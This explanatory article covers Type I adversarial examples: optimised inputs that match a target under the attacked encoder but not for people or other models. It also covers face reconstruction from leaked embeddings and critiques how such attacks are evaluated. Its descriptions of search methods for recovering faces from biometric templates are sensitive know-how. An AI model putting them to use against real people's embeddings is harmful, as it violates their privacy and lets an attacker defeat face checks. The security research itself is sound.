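# Optimised inputs that match a target under the attacked model but not to people or to other models

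## How an input can match a target for one model only

Many computer systems, such as face recognisers and search engines, decide whether two inputs match by measuring how close their embeddings are. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model called an encoder produces from an input. Developers train the encoder to give related inputs, such as two photographs of one person or a picture and its caption, embeddings that are close together, and unrelated inputs embeddings that are far apart. This works well on ordinary inputs, but the training does not guarantee it for every possible input. Anyone who can run the encoder many times can search for an input whose embedding is close to that of a chosen target, even though people see no resemblance and other models trained for the same task do not match the two.

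Some people search for these inputs on purpose, to get past a face check or to push a text to the top of search results. Others want a genuine likeness, such as the face behind a leaked embedding, but get an input that matches only under the attacked encoder. In both cases, that encoder gives the input an excellent score.

### Embeddings, thresholds and rankings

A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. For embeddings a and b, it is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths:

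cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

A cosine of 1 means that the embeddings point in the same direction, 0 that they are perpendicular, and −1 that they point in opposite directions. Many encoders scale every embedding to length 1, so the cosine is the sum of the products of corresponding entries. Some systems use Euclidean distance instead. For embeddings of length 1, the squared distance equals 2 − 2 cos(a, b), so the candidate with the higher cosine is always the closer one.

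A system that must answer yes or no needs a threshold. In face verification, as *UniTSFace* (2023) describes it, the operator picks a threshold between −1 and 1, and the system treats two photographs as the same person when their similarity reaches it. *FaceNet* (2015) defines the false accept rate at a given threshold as the share of all pairs showing different people that the system accepts. Operators estimate this rate on ordinary photographs, so it measures how often photographs of two strangers happen to reach the threshold. It doesn't cover pictures that someone has adjusted until the system accepted them.

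Search systems instead rank a bank of candidates by their cosine with the query. A candidate's rank is 1 plus the number of candidates that score higher, so the absolute score hardly matters. *SPOOK* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) tested an image-and-text encoder with nearly blank images. In that encoder, real photographs average a cosine of only about 0.27 with the correct caption for their class, but the correct caption still ranks first if all the wrong captions score lower.

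### Optimising an input against a fixed model

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, while the example inputs stay fixed. An attack of this kind keeps the weights fixed and uses a search procedure to adjust the input so that the model's score for the target rises. In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the weights and can compute whether to increase or decrease each pixel's value, then make many small changes. In a black-box attack, the attacker has access only to the outputs, but can change one pixel at random, keep the change if the score rises, undo it if not, and repeat.

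Salman, Shams and Liu (2024), in *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, used the white-box form of search to minimise the squared distance between an image's embedding and the target's. The search converged in about 3,000 to 25,000 steps, depending on the step size, and also worked when started from random noise. Neither form of search includes a term for resemblance, so any resemblance between the final image and the target is a by-product of raising the score.

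### A four-pixel example

Four pixels are enough to show the whole effect. Take a two-by-two image with brightness values x1 and x2 in the top row and x3 and x4 in the bottom row, and an encoder f that adds up each row:

f(x) = (x1 + x2, x3 + x4)

Let the target be (3, 1, 2, 2), a fairly even picture that is brightest at the top left. Its embedding is (4, 4). A stark checkerboard, (0, 4, 4, 0), has the embedding (4, 4) as well, so under f its cosine with the target is exactly 1. Now take a second encoder, g, that records the contrast within each row:

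g(x) = (x1 − x2, x3 − x4)

| Image | Embedding under f | Cosine with target under f | Embedding under g | Cosine with target under g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target (3, 1, 2, 2) | (4, 4) | 1 | (2, 0) | 1 |
| Second photograph (3.2, 0.8, 2.1, 1.9) | (4, 4) | 1 | (2.4, 0.2) | 0.997 |
| Checkerboard (0, 4, 4, 0) | (4, 4) | 1 | (−4, 4) | −0.71 |

A second photograph of the same subject differs a little from the first in every pixel, but it matches the target under both encoders. The checkerboard matches only under f, and under g it misses by a wide margin.

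A blind search finds the checkerboard easily. It can start from (0, 4, 0, 0), whose cosine with the target under f is 0.71, and raise x3 one unit at a time. Each step improves this cosine, the only measure the search has, taking it to 0.86, 0.95, 0.99 and then 1. Under g, the cosine rises only from −1 to −0.71, which is far from a match.

The checkerboard matches the target under f because the two differ only in how brightness is split between x1 and x2 and between x3 and x4, which doesn't affect either sum. Encoder g can tell them apart because it records those splits and discards the sums. Not every second encoder would help. An encoder h that records the total brightness and the difference between the rows, h(x) = (x1 + x2 + x3 + x4, x1 + x2 − x3 − x4), discards the same information as f, even though its outputs look different. It gives (8, 0) for both the target and the checkerboard.

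### From four pixels to 150,528

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Suppose a linear encoder, one that only forms weighted sums as f does, turns them into 512 numbers. Each number can rule out at most one independent direction of change, so the image can change in at least 150,528 − 512 = 150,016 independent directions without changing the embedding. A system that requires only that the cosine with the target's embedding exceed some threshold allows even more changes, because it also accepts embeddings near the target's.

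Real encoders are nonlinear, so the count holds for them only locally. Near any given image, the Jacobian, a table of derivatives, describes how a small change in each pixel changes each number in the embedding, as the linear encoder did. Far enough from that image, the Jacobian is different, and so is the set of harmless directions. Bradshaw (2026), in *What Your Model Threw Away and Why You'll Want It Back*, distinguishes the changes that preserve a model's output at one input from those that preserve it at every input, a set that is often trivial. Near a regular point, where the output values respond independently to changes in the input, the inputs that share one output form a smooth, curved surface whose dimension is still the number of input values minus the number of output values.

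In the encoder that Salman and colleagues examined, the Jacobian has 1,024 rows and 150,528 columns, so each image has at least 149,504 independent flat directions, along which a small change to the image barely alters the embedding. The embedding changed about 10,000 times more slowly along random flat directions than along the directions their search followed. A search can reach a target's embedding quickly by following steep directions, and many different images can share that embedding because so many directions are flat.

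In some networks, changing the input along certain directions never changes the output. Li and Short (2024), in *Null Space Properties of Neural Networks with Applications to Image Steganography*, trained a small digit classifier whose 784 input pixels feed into a first layer of only 32 units. Later layers cannot recover anything that the 32 weighted sums omit, so 752 directions never affect the answer. Li and Short used these directions to make pictures that look like one digit to a viewer but that the network classifies as another with high confidence. Convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image, usually don't have this weakness because their first layer rarely discards a direction completely.

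Even if a classifier's confidence is flat only locally, small steps along the flat directions can add up to a large change in the image. Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, started with a photograph of a goose and moved it step by step towards a photograph of a Scottish terrier. At each step they took the difference between the current image and the terrier, removed the part that would alter the classifier's confidence in "goose", moved a little along the rest, and corrected any small loss of confidence. The classifier, a standard network called ResNet-50, classified every image along the way as a goose with very high confidence, including the final one, which people see as a dog. Over about 1,000 starting images with five destinations each, the final images were nearly identical to the destination photographs, scoring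 0.99 on an index of structural similarity where 1 means identical.

### Type I adversarial examples

The best-known adversarial examples run the other way. There an attacker changes a photograph so slightly that people notice nothing, and the classifier's answer changes. Tang, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack Type I*, set the two failures side by side and named them after the two kinds of statistical error. Write f for the attacked model and r for the reference judgement, the verdict that counts as the truth about what an input shows, usually people's. For an original input x and an altered input x′:

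- Type I adversarial example: f(x′) = f(x) and r(x′) ≠ r(x). The model's answer stays the same and the reference judgement changes.
- Type II adversarial example, the familiar small perturbation: f(x′) ≠ f(x) and r(x′) = r(x).

*Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (Ho, Koh and colleagues, 2025) uses the same pair of conditions. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls Type I "invariance-based" and Type II "perturbation-based". The four-pixel example meets the Type I conditions, with the target as x and the checkerboard as x′. For a system with a threshold, "the same answer" means that the system accepts both inputs as the target.

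Tang and colleagues attribute Type II examples to features that the model uses and people do not, and Type I examples to features that people use and the model lacks. Their clearest illustration is a network trained to tell points on an inner sphere from points on an outer one, in 100 dimensions. The network could detect only 90 of the 100 coordinates. It still made fewer than one error in 10,000 on random test points, because those 90 coordinates carry about nine tenths of a random point's squared length, which is enough to tell which sphere it is on. But enlarging the other ten coordinates can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the network's output, a gap that high accuracy on ordinary data did not reveal.

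Another experiment started from 1,000 portraits of real faces and changed each face's apparent gender while keeping it close enough to the original for FaceNet to treat both as the same person. Thirty annotators checked whether the result was still a face and whether its apparent gender had changed. The average success rate was 69.8%.

Defences against small perturbations may not help against Type I examples. Tang and colleagues tested a detector that compares a classifier's output on an image with its output on a coarsened copy. At a setting that flagged 5% of clean digits, it flagged 73% to 90% of the small perturbations, depending on the method that produced them, but under 8% of the Type I examples. Training against small perturbations can even make a network more vulnerable to Type I examples. Balasubramanian and colleagues measured ResNet-50's confidence in an image's original class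 across the region between that image and two end points that look unlike it. The average confidence was 0.56 for the ordinary network and 0.83 for a version trained against small perturbations.

Whether an image counts as a Type I example or a small perturbation depends partly on the starting image. The terrier that the classifier labels "goose" is a Type I example if the search began with the goose, but a small perturbation if it began with the terrier. Median confidence in the class drops to nearly zero along the straight line between a genuine photograph and an image that a standard small-perturbation attack has pushed into the same class, but it stays close to 1 between the goose and the end points that look unlike it. Many optimised inputs also have no recognisable photograph nearby from which a small perturbation could have started.

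### Early work on unrecognisable images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, drew wide attention to such images. They attacked AlexNet, a classifier trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, with an evolutionary search that mutated images at random and kept each one that beat the previous best score for any class. When they mutated pixels independently, the images looked like television static. After 20,000 generations the median confidence was only 21.59%, though for 45 classes the search found images scoring above 99%. When they evolved small formulas that produce regular patterns, the median reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations, and many images scored 99.99% or more. Some patterns contained a feature of the class, such as the red stitching of a baseball, which people could spot once they knew the label.

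One explanation is that a classifier divides the whole space of possible images among its classes, and the region it assigns to a class can be far larger than the part that real examples occupy. The classifier gives high confidence to an image deep inside that region, no matter how little the image resembles a photograph.

The images also had some effect on other networks. AlexNet gave the same label as GoogLeNet, a differently built classifier, to 20.7% of the images evolved on GoogLeNet, against a chance rate of about 0.1%. Even two copies of AlexNet that differed only in their random starting weights agreed on the label for only 64% of images, and both were at least 99% confident for only 6%. When Nguyen and colleagues evolved images against the average score of three networks, they still reached 90% confidence in 231 classes.

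Newer architectures still have this problem. Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, repeated both searches and added ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. With the original budget for independent pixel mutations, median confidence was about 26% for AlexNet, 29% for ResNet-50 and 95% for the transformer.

### What a maximised score is worth

Anyone who reports such a result has to choose a person or model to judge it. *Black-Box Face Recovery from Identity Features* (Razzhigaev, Kireev and colleagues, 2020), a study of faces recovered from embeddings, calls the attacked model a "dependent critic" when it judges the result, and a different network an "independent critic". People can also be independent critics. An independent critic must have taken no part in the optimisation, which rules out all three networks whose average score Nguyen and colleagues maximised. Even that is not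 always enough, because encoder h took no part in the search against f but would still have accepted the checkerboard as a match.

Acceptance by a dependent critic is weak evidence of a match. Suppose a face system accepts 95% of genuine pairs and one in 1,000 pairs of different people. For two ordinary photographs, acceptance is 950 times as likely if they show the same person as if they do not, so it is strong evidence that they do. But if someone has adjusted one of the photographs until the system accepted it, the system would have accepted it whether or not it came to look like the person. The ratio then falls towards 1, and acceptance provides almost no evidence.

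In the four-pixel case, if brightness runs in whole steps from 0 to 4, 25 images have the embedding (4, 4), and f gives each of them a cosine of 1. At a threshold of 0.9, encoder g accepts only the target itself and (4, 0, 2, 2). A search against f may stop at any of the 25 with the same final score.

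## Faces recovered from a face recogniser's embeddings

Face recognition systems usually store an embedding of each enrolled person's face instead of a photograph, partly because a list of a few hundred numbers looks harmless if it leaks. An attacker who obtains an embedding can search for a face that produces it. Researchers call this template inversion or model inversion.

When comparing versions of their own attack, Razzhigaev, Kireev and colleagues (2020) warned that a recovered face might score high against the true photograph without looking like the same person, or even like a face. They called such an image an "adversarial face" and pointed out that two earlier studies had used the attacked network itself to judge recovered faces.

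### A search built from smooth blobs

Razzhigaev and colleagues ran a black-box attack on ArcFace, a widely used face recogniser. They built each face out of Gaussian blobs, soft spots that fade smoothly from the centre outwards, each with its own position, height, width and strength. At every step the program drew a batch of random blobs, added each one to its own copy of the current image, sent the copies to ArcFace and kept the copy with the lowest loss. The loss compares the target's embedding y with the candidate's embedding y′:

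L(y, y′) = λ (|y| − |y′|)² − cos(y, y′), with λ = 0.0025

The first term penalises embeddings of the wrong length, which the cosine ignores, and the second rewards a high cosine. A difference of 10 in length counts as much as a drop of 0.25 in cosine. Without the first term, searches that began from a blob did not converge on anything like a face. The starting blob was the best match among 4,480 face-shaped blobs, and the program faded it by 1% at every step. Starting from a real face also worked, but the result kept that face's outline.

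The loss does not measure whether the image looks like a face, so that resemblance had to come from the building blocks. Razzhigaev and colleagues also tried sine waves, polynomials and random noise, but only the blobs worked well. They suggested two reasons. A blob changes one area and leaves the rest of the image nearly untouched, which makes the search easier to control. Blobs also consist mostly of low frequencies (gradual changes in brightness), so they can hardly form the fine, meaningless patterns that a search over single pixels can produce. The explanation is plausible, but they gave no figures for the alternatives.

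The search also added the mirror image of every blob, because faces are roughly symmetrical. This shrinks the space of possible images and removes many lopsided ones that ArcFace might have accepted. With symmetry, the search reached a higher score under ArcFace in 300,000 queries than without it in 400,000.

The recovered faces are grey. For most photographs, conversion to grey barely changes the ArcFace embedding, so the embedding holds little information about colour. When Razzhigaev and colleagues ran the search in colour, the faces had the right shapes but unnatural-looking colours. Colour is thus a visible example of the flat directions described earlier.

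### Scores under ArcFace and FaceNet

The experiment used one photograph each of 200 people. Half came from MS-Celeb-1M, ArcFace's training set, and half from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard test set. To exclude people who were also in the training set, Razzhigaev and colleagues dropped anyone in LFW whose cosine similarity to a training identity was 0.4 or higher. FaceNet, which has a different architecture and was trained on different photographs, served as the independent critic.

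The rival method was NBNet, a neural network that turns an embedding into an image in a single pass. Razzhigaev and colleagues retrained it on ArcFace embeddings. The table gives the average cosine similarity between the recovered face and the original photograph. The NBNet figures are for its colour version, which did better.

| Photographs | Method | ArcFace (attacked) | FaceNet (independent) |
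|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | Blobs | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| LFW | NBNet | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| MS-Celeb-1M | Blobs | 0.89 | 0.42 |
| MS-Celeb-1M | NBNet | 0.26 | 0.38 |

The blobs rank first in every comparison, including the independent check with FaceNet, but their lead is much smaller there. On LFW, it falls from 0.65 under ArcFace to 0.11 under FaceNet, and on MS-Celeb-1M, from 0.63 to 0.04.

Much of the blob search's lead over NBNet under ArcFace arises because the search directly maximises the ArcFace cosine, the same score used to compare them. NBNet is instead trained to reduce the difference between the recovered image and the original photograph, measured in pixels and in the features of another network.

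Even the lead of 0.11 is uncertain. A year later, *Darker than Black-Box* (Razzhigaev, Kireev and colleagues, 2021) reported NBNet averages of 0.44 under ArcFace and 0.39 under FaceNet on LFW, although both papers describe training NBNet in the same way. The figures for the blobs were unchanged, so their lead under FaceNet fell to 0.06.

### Why 0.90 and 0.45 have no common scale

The same cosine can mean different things under different recognisers, so the two LFW averages do not show that the faces matched half as well under FaceNet as under ArcFace. Suppose that under one recogniser two photographs of the same person typically score 0.55 and photographs of two strangers 0.05. A score of 0.45 is then close to a normal match. Under another recogniser, where the typical scores are 0.80 and 0.40, 0.45 is close to the score for two strangers. NBNet's faces came from ArcFace embeddings yet scored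 higher under FaceNet, which shows that the scales differ in practice.

Even for a single recogniser, the threshold for a match can differ between datasets. Mai, Cao and colleagues (2017) introduced NBNet in *On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates*, where they set FaceNet's threshold to accept 0.1% of pairs showing different people. The threshold was 0.51 on LFW and 0.80 on FRGC, whose photographs were taken under more controlled conditions. They used a different release of FaceNet from the 2020 study, so their thresholds don't establish what 0.45 means there.

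Interpreting that number requires FaceNet's scores for same-person and different-person pairs, on the same kind of photographs. Razzhigaev and colleagues plotted the recovered faces' scores but gave neither distribution for either recogniser. An average of 0.45 is therefore not enough to support their statement that the independent network can identify the person. The leads of 0.65 and 0.11 have the same weakness, because they are distances on two different scales.

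Razzhigaev and colleagues reported no opinion scores from viewers, though they mentioned them as an alternative to scoring the faces with a second network. When they inspected the images themselves, the blob faces with high FaceNet scores looked well formed and those with low scores looked unnatural, which is some evidence that FaceNet was measuring likeness. NBNet's faces, however, looked good regardless of their scores.

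### Testing against another photograph

A recovered face can also fit one photograph too closely, copying its lighting or pose along with the person's features. Mai and colleagues used two tests to distinguish a match to the photograph from a match to the person. The same-photograph test compares the recovered face with the photograph that produced the stolen embedding, and the other-photograph test compares it with a different photograph of the same person. Researchers call these type-I and type-II attacks, which are unrelated to Type I adversarial examples.

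At the LFW threshold of 0.51, faces reconstructed by one version of NBNet matched the original photograph 94.37% of the time and a different photograph of the same person 58.05% of the time. Genuine photographs matched a different photograph of the same person 97.33% of the time. On FRGC, the best version's match rate was 73.76% against the original photograph and 38.39% against a different one. Much of the apparent success therefore depended on comparing the reconstruction with the particular photograph it came from.

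FaceNet, the attacked model, scored both tests. This suits the goal Mai and colleagues assumed, which is to log in to the system that leaked the embedding. Such an attacker only needs FaceNet to accept the face. FaceNet's acceptance doesn't show that a person or another system would recognise the face, and Mai and colleagues left attacks on other recognisers to future work.

Otroshi Shahreza, George and Marcel (2024), in *Face Reconstruction from Face Embeddings using Adapter to a Face Foundation Model*, built this distinction into their design. They separate the system that leaked the embedding from the system the attacker tries to enter, though the same recogniser can serve as both. They also report how often each recogniser accepts genuine pairs at a threshold that allows one false match in 1,000. On LFW, ArcFace accepts 96.40% of genuine pairs and a recogniser called RepVGG accepts 58.07%.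 An attack that succeeds half the time therefore comes close to the rate for genuine pairs on RepVGG but falls far below it on ArcFace.

The other-photograph test also raises a doubt about the 2020 ranking. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space*, collected published accuracies for LFW pairs in which a recovered face replaces one photograph of each same-person pair. Under ArcFace, the blobs reached 89.10% and NBNet 87.32%, but under FaceNet, NBNet led by 17 points, with 92.48% to the blobs' 75.07%. The paper does not specify which recogniser this NBNet had attacked. If it was FaceNet, the comparison favours NBNet as the original one favoured the blobs, because the method was scored by the recogniser it had attacked.

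### Attacks that see only a similarity score

Many services return a similarity score but not the embeddings. The 2021 attack by Razzhigaev and colleagues needs only that score. It replaces the blobs with 1,024 eigenfaces, face-like patterns learned from public portraits, and adds random mixtures of them to the image. Because almost any mixture looks roughly like a face, the search is narrower. With 50,000 queries per face, the average cosine similarity on LFW rose to 0.97 under ArcFace and 0.62 under FaceNet.

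The tests behind this design show that the attacked model's score revealed little once it was high. Adding two refinements to the eigenfaces, one for symmetry and one to make random mixtures look more like faces, raised the ArcFace average only from 0.96 to 0.97, but raised the FaceNet average from 0.47 to 0.62. A researcher who looked only at ArcFace would have seen no reason to keep either refinement. Using only the second refinement gave a slightly higher ArcFace average than using both, at 0.98, but a lower FaceNet average, at 0.55.

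In a verification test on LFW, ArcFace was right more often with the recovered faces (99.83%) than with genuine photographs (99.71%), while FaceNet's accuracy fell from 97.67% to 94.59%. Fitting the faces to ArcFace explains both results more simply than Razzhigaev and colleagues' suggestion that the search cleans up the image and removes obstructions such as hands or glasses. A cleaner image ought to help FaceNet as well.

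The 2025 attack by Razzhigaev and colleagues also uses eigenfaces and similarity scores. They ran it in both directions, first against ArcFace and then against FaceNet. Testing both directions matters because a low score from an independent critic might only mean that the critic is strict. The table gives the accuracies on AgeDB-30, a test set that pairs photographs of people at different ages.

| Recogniser attacked | Accuracy under ArcFace | Accuracy under FaceNet |
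|---|---|---|
| None (genuine photographs) | 98.22% | 91.55% |
| ArcFace | 98.10% | 82.00% |
| FaceNet | 83.47% | 90.58% |

The attacked recogniser's accuracy on the recovered faces stayed within one point of its accuracy on genuine photographs, while the other recogniser's fell by 10 to 15 points. This was true whichever of the two was attacked, so a difference in strictness alone cannot explain the gap.

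Razzhigaev and colleagues also tracked both scores during the search. The ArcFace score was still rising after 45,000 steps, but the FaceNet score levelled off after 20,000 to 25,000 steps and sometimes fell afterwards, so they stopped at 20,000. This was sensible, but it meant they used FaceNet to choose the length of the search. They also used its results on LFW to choose the number of restarts and other settings. They never used FaceNet to guide the search for an individual face, but this tuning probably makes the final method's FaceNet scores on LFW slightly too high.

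### Averages that include the attacked recogniser

In *DiffMI*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a diffusion model, a generator that turns random noise into realistic portraits. Their program adjusts the noise until the cosine similarity between the portrait's embedding and the target's reaches 0.98 or 0.99, roughly the highest for two genuine photographs of one person. They count a face that matches the target only under the attacked model as a failure, and they test every face on FaceNet, ArcFace, and two recognisers designed to resist inversion, DCTDP and PartialFace.

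Their headline figure is nevertheless an average over all four, including the one attacked. The obvious objection is that part of the bias stays in. How much stays is easy to work out. If the attacked model passes a share a of the comparisons and the other recognisers pass m on average, the mean over n recognisers is

m + (a − m) / n

With four recognisers, a quarter of the gap remains. An attack whose faces fooled the attacked model every time and the other three never would still score 25%. Wang and colleagues published the result for each recogniser, so anyone can redo the average without the attacked one. These are the other-photograph results on LFW:

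| Recogniser attacked | Pass rate under it | Mean of the other three | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 98.56% | 66.49% | 74.51% |
| PartialFace | 98.84% | 79.61% | 84.42% |
| DCTDP | 99.44% | 90.67% | 92.87% |
| ArcFace | 99.64% | 93.08% | 94.72% |

The objection is correct that including the attacked model inflates success rates, by 8 points in the worst case and under 2 in the best. Excluding it doesn't change the ranking of the four recognisers or of the six attacks that Wang and colleagues tried on ArcFace, but including it favours attacks whose faces transfer poorly to other models. Without the attacked model, the success rate of their own method drops from 94.72% to 93.08%, while that of a plain search through the same generator, without their safeguards, drops from 75.70% to 67.75%.

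Wang and colleagues gave two reasons for including the attacked model among the judges. First, leaving it out would give each attacked recogniser a different panel of judges, and some panels would be stricter than others. This matters when comparing how vulnerable different recognisers are, but not when comparing attacks on one recogniser, because the remaining three judges are then the same for every attack. Second, an attacker may also want to enter the attacked system. That is true, but it would be better to report entry separately than to combine it with the results from the other models.

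Stopping the search early was meant to prevent overfitting, but it mainly saved time. When Wang and colleagues let the attack on PartialFace run longer, the average rose from 84.42% to 85.31%. PartialFace was already so close to 100% that it could account for at most 0.29 points of the rise, so the other three must have improved too. The late decline that Razzhigaev and colleagues saw under FaceNet is therefore not inevitable. A generator that produces only plausible portraits may make such a decline less likely.

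Wang and colleagues also asked ten people to judge faces recovered from PartialFace. Shown a recovered face and the original person, the participants said that the two matched in 71.5% of cases on LFW. This was lower than the rate for any of the four recognisers in the same-photograph test on the full LFW sample, where PartialFace had accepted every face and the other three between 91% and 99%. Wang and colleagues describe no mismatched pairs in the participants' task, so it does not measure how often people would have said yes to a stranger. In a second task, which avoids that problem, participants had to pick the right person from three candidates, with the wrong ones chosen to look similar. They succeeded in about 81% of cases, against 33% for guessing, so most of these faces did resemble the original person.

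### Accepting only a disjoint recogniser's verdict

Under a stricter rule, a recovered face counts as a success only if it is accepted by a "disjoint" recogniser, meaning one other than the model whose embedding the attacker inverted. George, Yeh and colleagues (2026) used this rule in *From Measurement to Mitigation* to test whether people's faces can be recovered from the embeddings of general-purpose image encoders such as CLIP. The disjoint recognisers were ArcFace and AdaFace, each with a threshold at which it wrongly accepts strangers as often as it wrongly rejects genuine pairs.

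For the general-purpose encoders, both judges were disjoint, and four kinds of attack succeeded between 0% and 9% of the time. Some of those successes may be due to chance, because about 4% of randomly generated faces passed the same-photograph test in two of the settings Wang and colleagues tested, which also used celebrity portraits and thresholds of this type.

For embeddings from ArcFace itself, George and colleagues report success rates of 67% to 100%. They describe all these rates as averages over both judges, which would make ArcFace a judge of attacks on itself. Averaging over two judges would hide half of any gap between them, so a rate of 67% could mean that ArcFace accepted every face and AdaFace only 34% of them.

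In *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models*, Han, Li and Denzler (2026) scored each attack with four recognisers other than the attacked one, each at a threshold that accepts 1% of different-person pairs. When they attacked the recogniser IRSE50, their best method had an average success rate of 83.7% across the other four. The same generator averaged 7.5% when they fed it the stolen embeddings without first converting them to its own format, which is a useful baseline.

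Their results also show the danger of relying on a single disjoint judge. An older attack on MinusFace, a privacy-protecting recogniser, succeeded 68.0% of the time under one of the four judges but at most 5.6% under each of the other three.

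## Model inversion judged by a second classifier

Model inversion can also start from a classifier and a name instead of a leaked embedding. Suppose a company trains a network to tell its 530 employees apart by their faces. Anyone who obtains the network can choose one employee's label and search for a face that the network assigns to that label with high confidence. If the result looks like the employee, the attacker has learned what a stranger looks like from the network alone.

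Researchers usually measure the success of model inversion attacks with a second classifier, which they train on the same private photographs as the attacked model to recognise the same people. They treat it as an independent check because the attack does not use it in the search. But Ho and colleagues found that, in most of the cases they tested, the second classifier accepted the majority of reconstructions that showed the wrong person.

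### Identity loss and image prior

Most later attacks build on a method that Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *The Secret Revealer*, introduced. The attacker first trains a generative adversarial network on public photographs of other people. This network has two parts. A generator, G, turns a list of random numbers z (the latent vector) into a face, and a discriminator, D, scores how realistic an image is. The attacker then keeps both fixed and searches for the z that minimises

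L(z) = −D(G(z)) − λ log C(G(z)), with λ = 100

Here C(G(z)) is the probability the attacked classifier gives the chosen label. The first term, the prior loss, penalises images that score as unrealistic. The second, the identity loss, penalises low confidence in the label. Raising that confidence from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers the total loss by about 220. Zhang and colleagues ran 1,500 steps from each of five random starting points and kept the result with the lowest identity loss.

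An earlier attack used the identity loss alone and adjusted the pixels directly. Against deep networks it produced meaningless patterns, much like the static that Nguyen and colleagues evolved, yet the attacked networks assigned every pattern to the intended person. The image prior rules out static because the generator can produce little except faces. But it doesn't ensure that the face belongs to the right person, and the only term that concerns identity is the attacked classifier's score.

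### Why researchers added a second classifier

*Deep Models Under the GAN* (2017) warned that model inversion can produce an input that looks nothing like the class it is supposed to reveal. Comparing the result with the private photographs pixel by pixel is not a reliable test, because a face that the search has shifted or rotated differs from them in nearly every pixel but can still identify the person.

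Zhang and colleagues therefore trained an evaluation classifier and counted a reconstruction as successful if this classifier gave it the intended label. The classifier had to differ from the attacked network, since a reconstruction may overfit that network, and had to be accurate on ordinary photographs, of which it recognised 96%. For the three networks they attacked, it accepted 28%, 44% and 46% of the new attack's faces as the intended person, and none of the earlier attack's patterns. It also accepted none of the faces from a control that used the image prior but ignored the attacked network, so realism alone does not explain the new attack's successes.

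The check thus exposed a failure that the attacked network could not, and researchers began to treat it as a substitute for human viewers. Chen, Kahla and colleagues (2020) called it a "proxy for a human observer" in *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks*. The check worked especially well in one of their experiments, where they attacked a network that recognises only the digits 0 to 4, using a generator trained only on 5 to 9. Zhang and colleagues' method tended to produce a 6 when the target was 0. The attacked network classified these images as 0 with high confidence, because it had no label for 6 and a 6 looks more like a 0 than a 1. The evaluation classifier could recognise all ten digits, and it assigned the target label to only 8% of the attack's images.

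That evaluation classifier had a wider task than the attacked network. In the face experiments, however, the two classifiers usually have labels for exactly the same people. Neither has a label for "somebody else", so both must assign every image to one of those people.

Reported success rates nevertheless rose quickly. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Pseudo Label-Guided Model Inversion Attack via Conditional Generative Adversarial Network*, reached 97% to 100% on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. They tried to exclude deceptive images by requiring a high score from the attacked network even after random cropping, rotation and colour changes. They too treated the evaluation classifier as a stand-in for a person. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) still relied on such classifiers, which were about 95% and 97% accurate on ordinary photographs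 from two sets of faces.

### Failed reconstructions that the second classifier accepts

Ho and colleagues tested the evaluation classifier on images it should reject. They ran attacks, collected the reconstructions that failed a reference identity check, and counted how many of these the evaluation classifier still gave the intended label. For comparison, they took an equal number of photographs of unrelated people and randomly paired each with one of the private identities.

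| Attack and attacked network | Evaluation classifier | Failed reconstructions accepted | Unrelated photographs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPA on ResNet18 | InceptionV3 | 89.04% | 0.94% |
| PPA on ResNet18 | MaxViT | 73.95% | 0.22% |
| PLG-MI on VGG16 | FaceNet112 | 97.55% | 0.00% |

The Plug-and-Play Attack (PPA) searches the latent space of a high-resolution face generator, and PLG-MI is the attack by Yuan and colleagues. MaxViT, a vision transformer with a very different design from ResNet18, still accepted about three quarters of the failures, so changing the architecture removed only a small part of the problem.

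A failed reconstruction that the attacked network still classifies as the target is a Type I adversarial example. Ho and colleagues argue that such images transfer easily to the evaluation classifier because it learned the same task from the same photographs. They describe the reference check in this experiment only as an "oracle", but in their larger comparison the reference is a language model that also accepts images.

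### Twenty-seven setups and a new judge

The larger comparison covers 27 setups, 23 against ordinary networks and four against networks with a defence. The setups use five attacks, two sets of celebrity faces and one set of dog breeds. For each reconstruction, Ho and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash, a multimodal language model from Google, a picture that combined the reconstruction with four randomly chosen private photographs of the target. They asked whether the reconstruction showed the same individual and required a yes or no answer. They told the model to allow for ageing, lighting, hairstyle and glasses.

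They chose Gemini, a general-purpose model, because its training differs from that of the attacked classifier, which should make transfer less likely. Gemini can also reject everyone in the reference photographs as a match, whereas the evaluation classifier always picks the best of several hundred names.

The next table uses Gemini's verdict as the ground truth, as Ho and colleagues do. The last two columns give the evaluation classifier's true-positive rate (the share of Gemini's matches that it accepts) and false-positive rate (the share of Gemini's non-matches that it accepts).

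| Attack, network and source of the generator's training images | Success, Gemini | Success, classifier | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPA, ResNet18, photographs | 28.37% | 91.39% | 94.58% | 90.09% |
| IF-GMI, ResNet18, artworks | 1.56% | 72.50% | 90.91% | 72.21% |
| PLG-MI, VGG16, other CelebA faces | 73.73% | 98.73% | 98.46% | 99.49% |
| KED-MI, VGG16, photographs | 38.07% | 42.47% | 44.31% | 41.33% |
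| PPA, ResNeSt101, animal photographs (dog breeds) | 74.58% | 81.98% | 89.11% | 61.07% |

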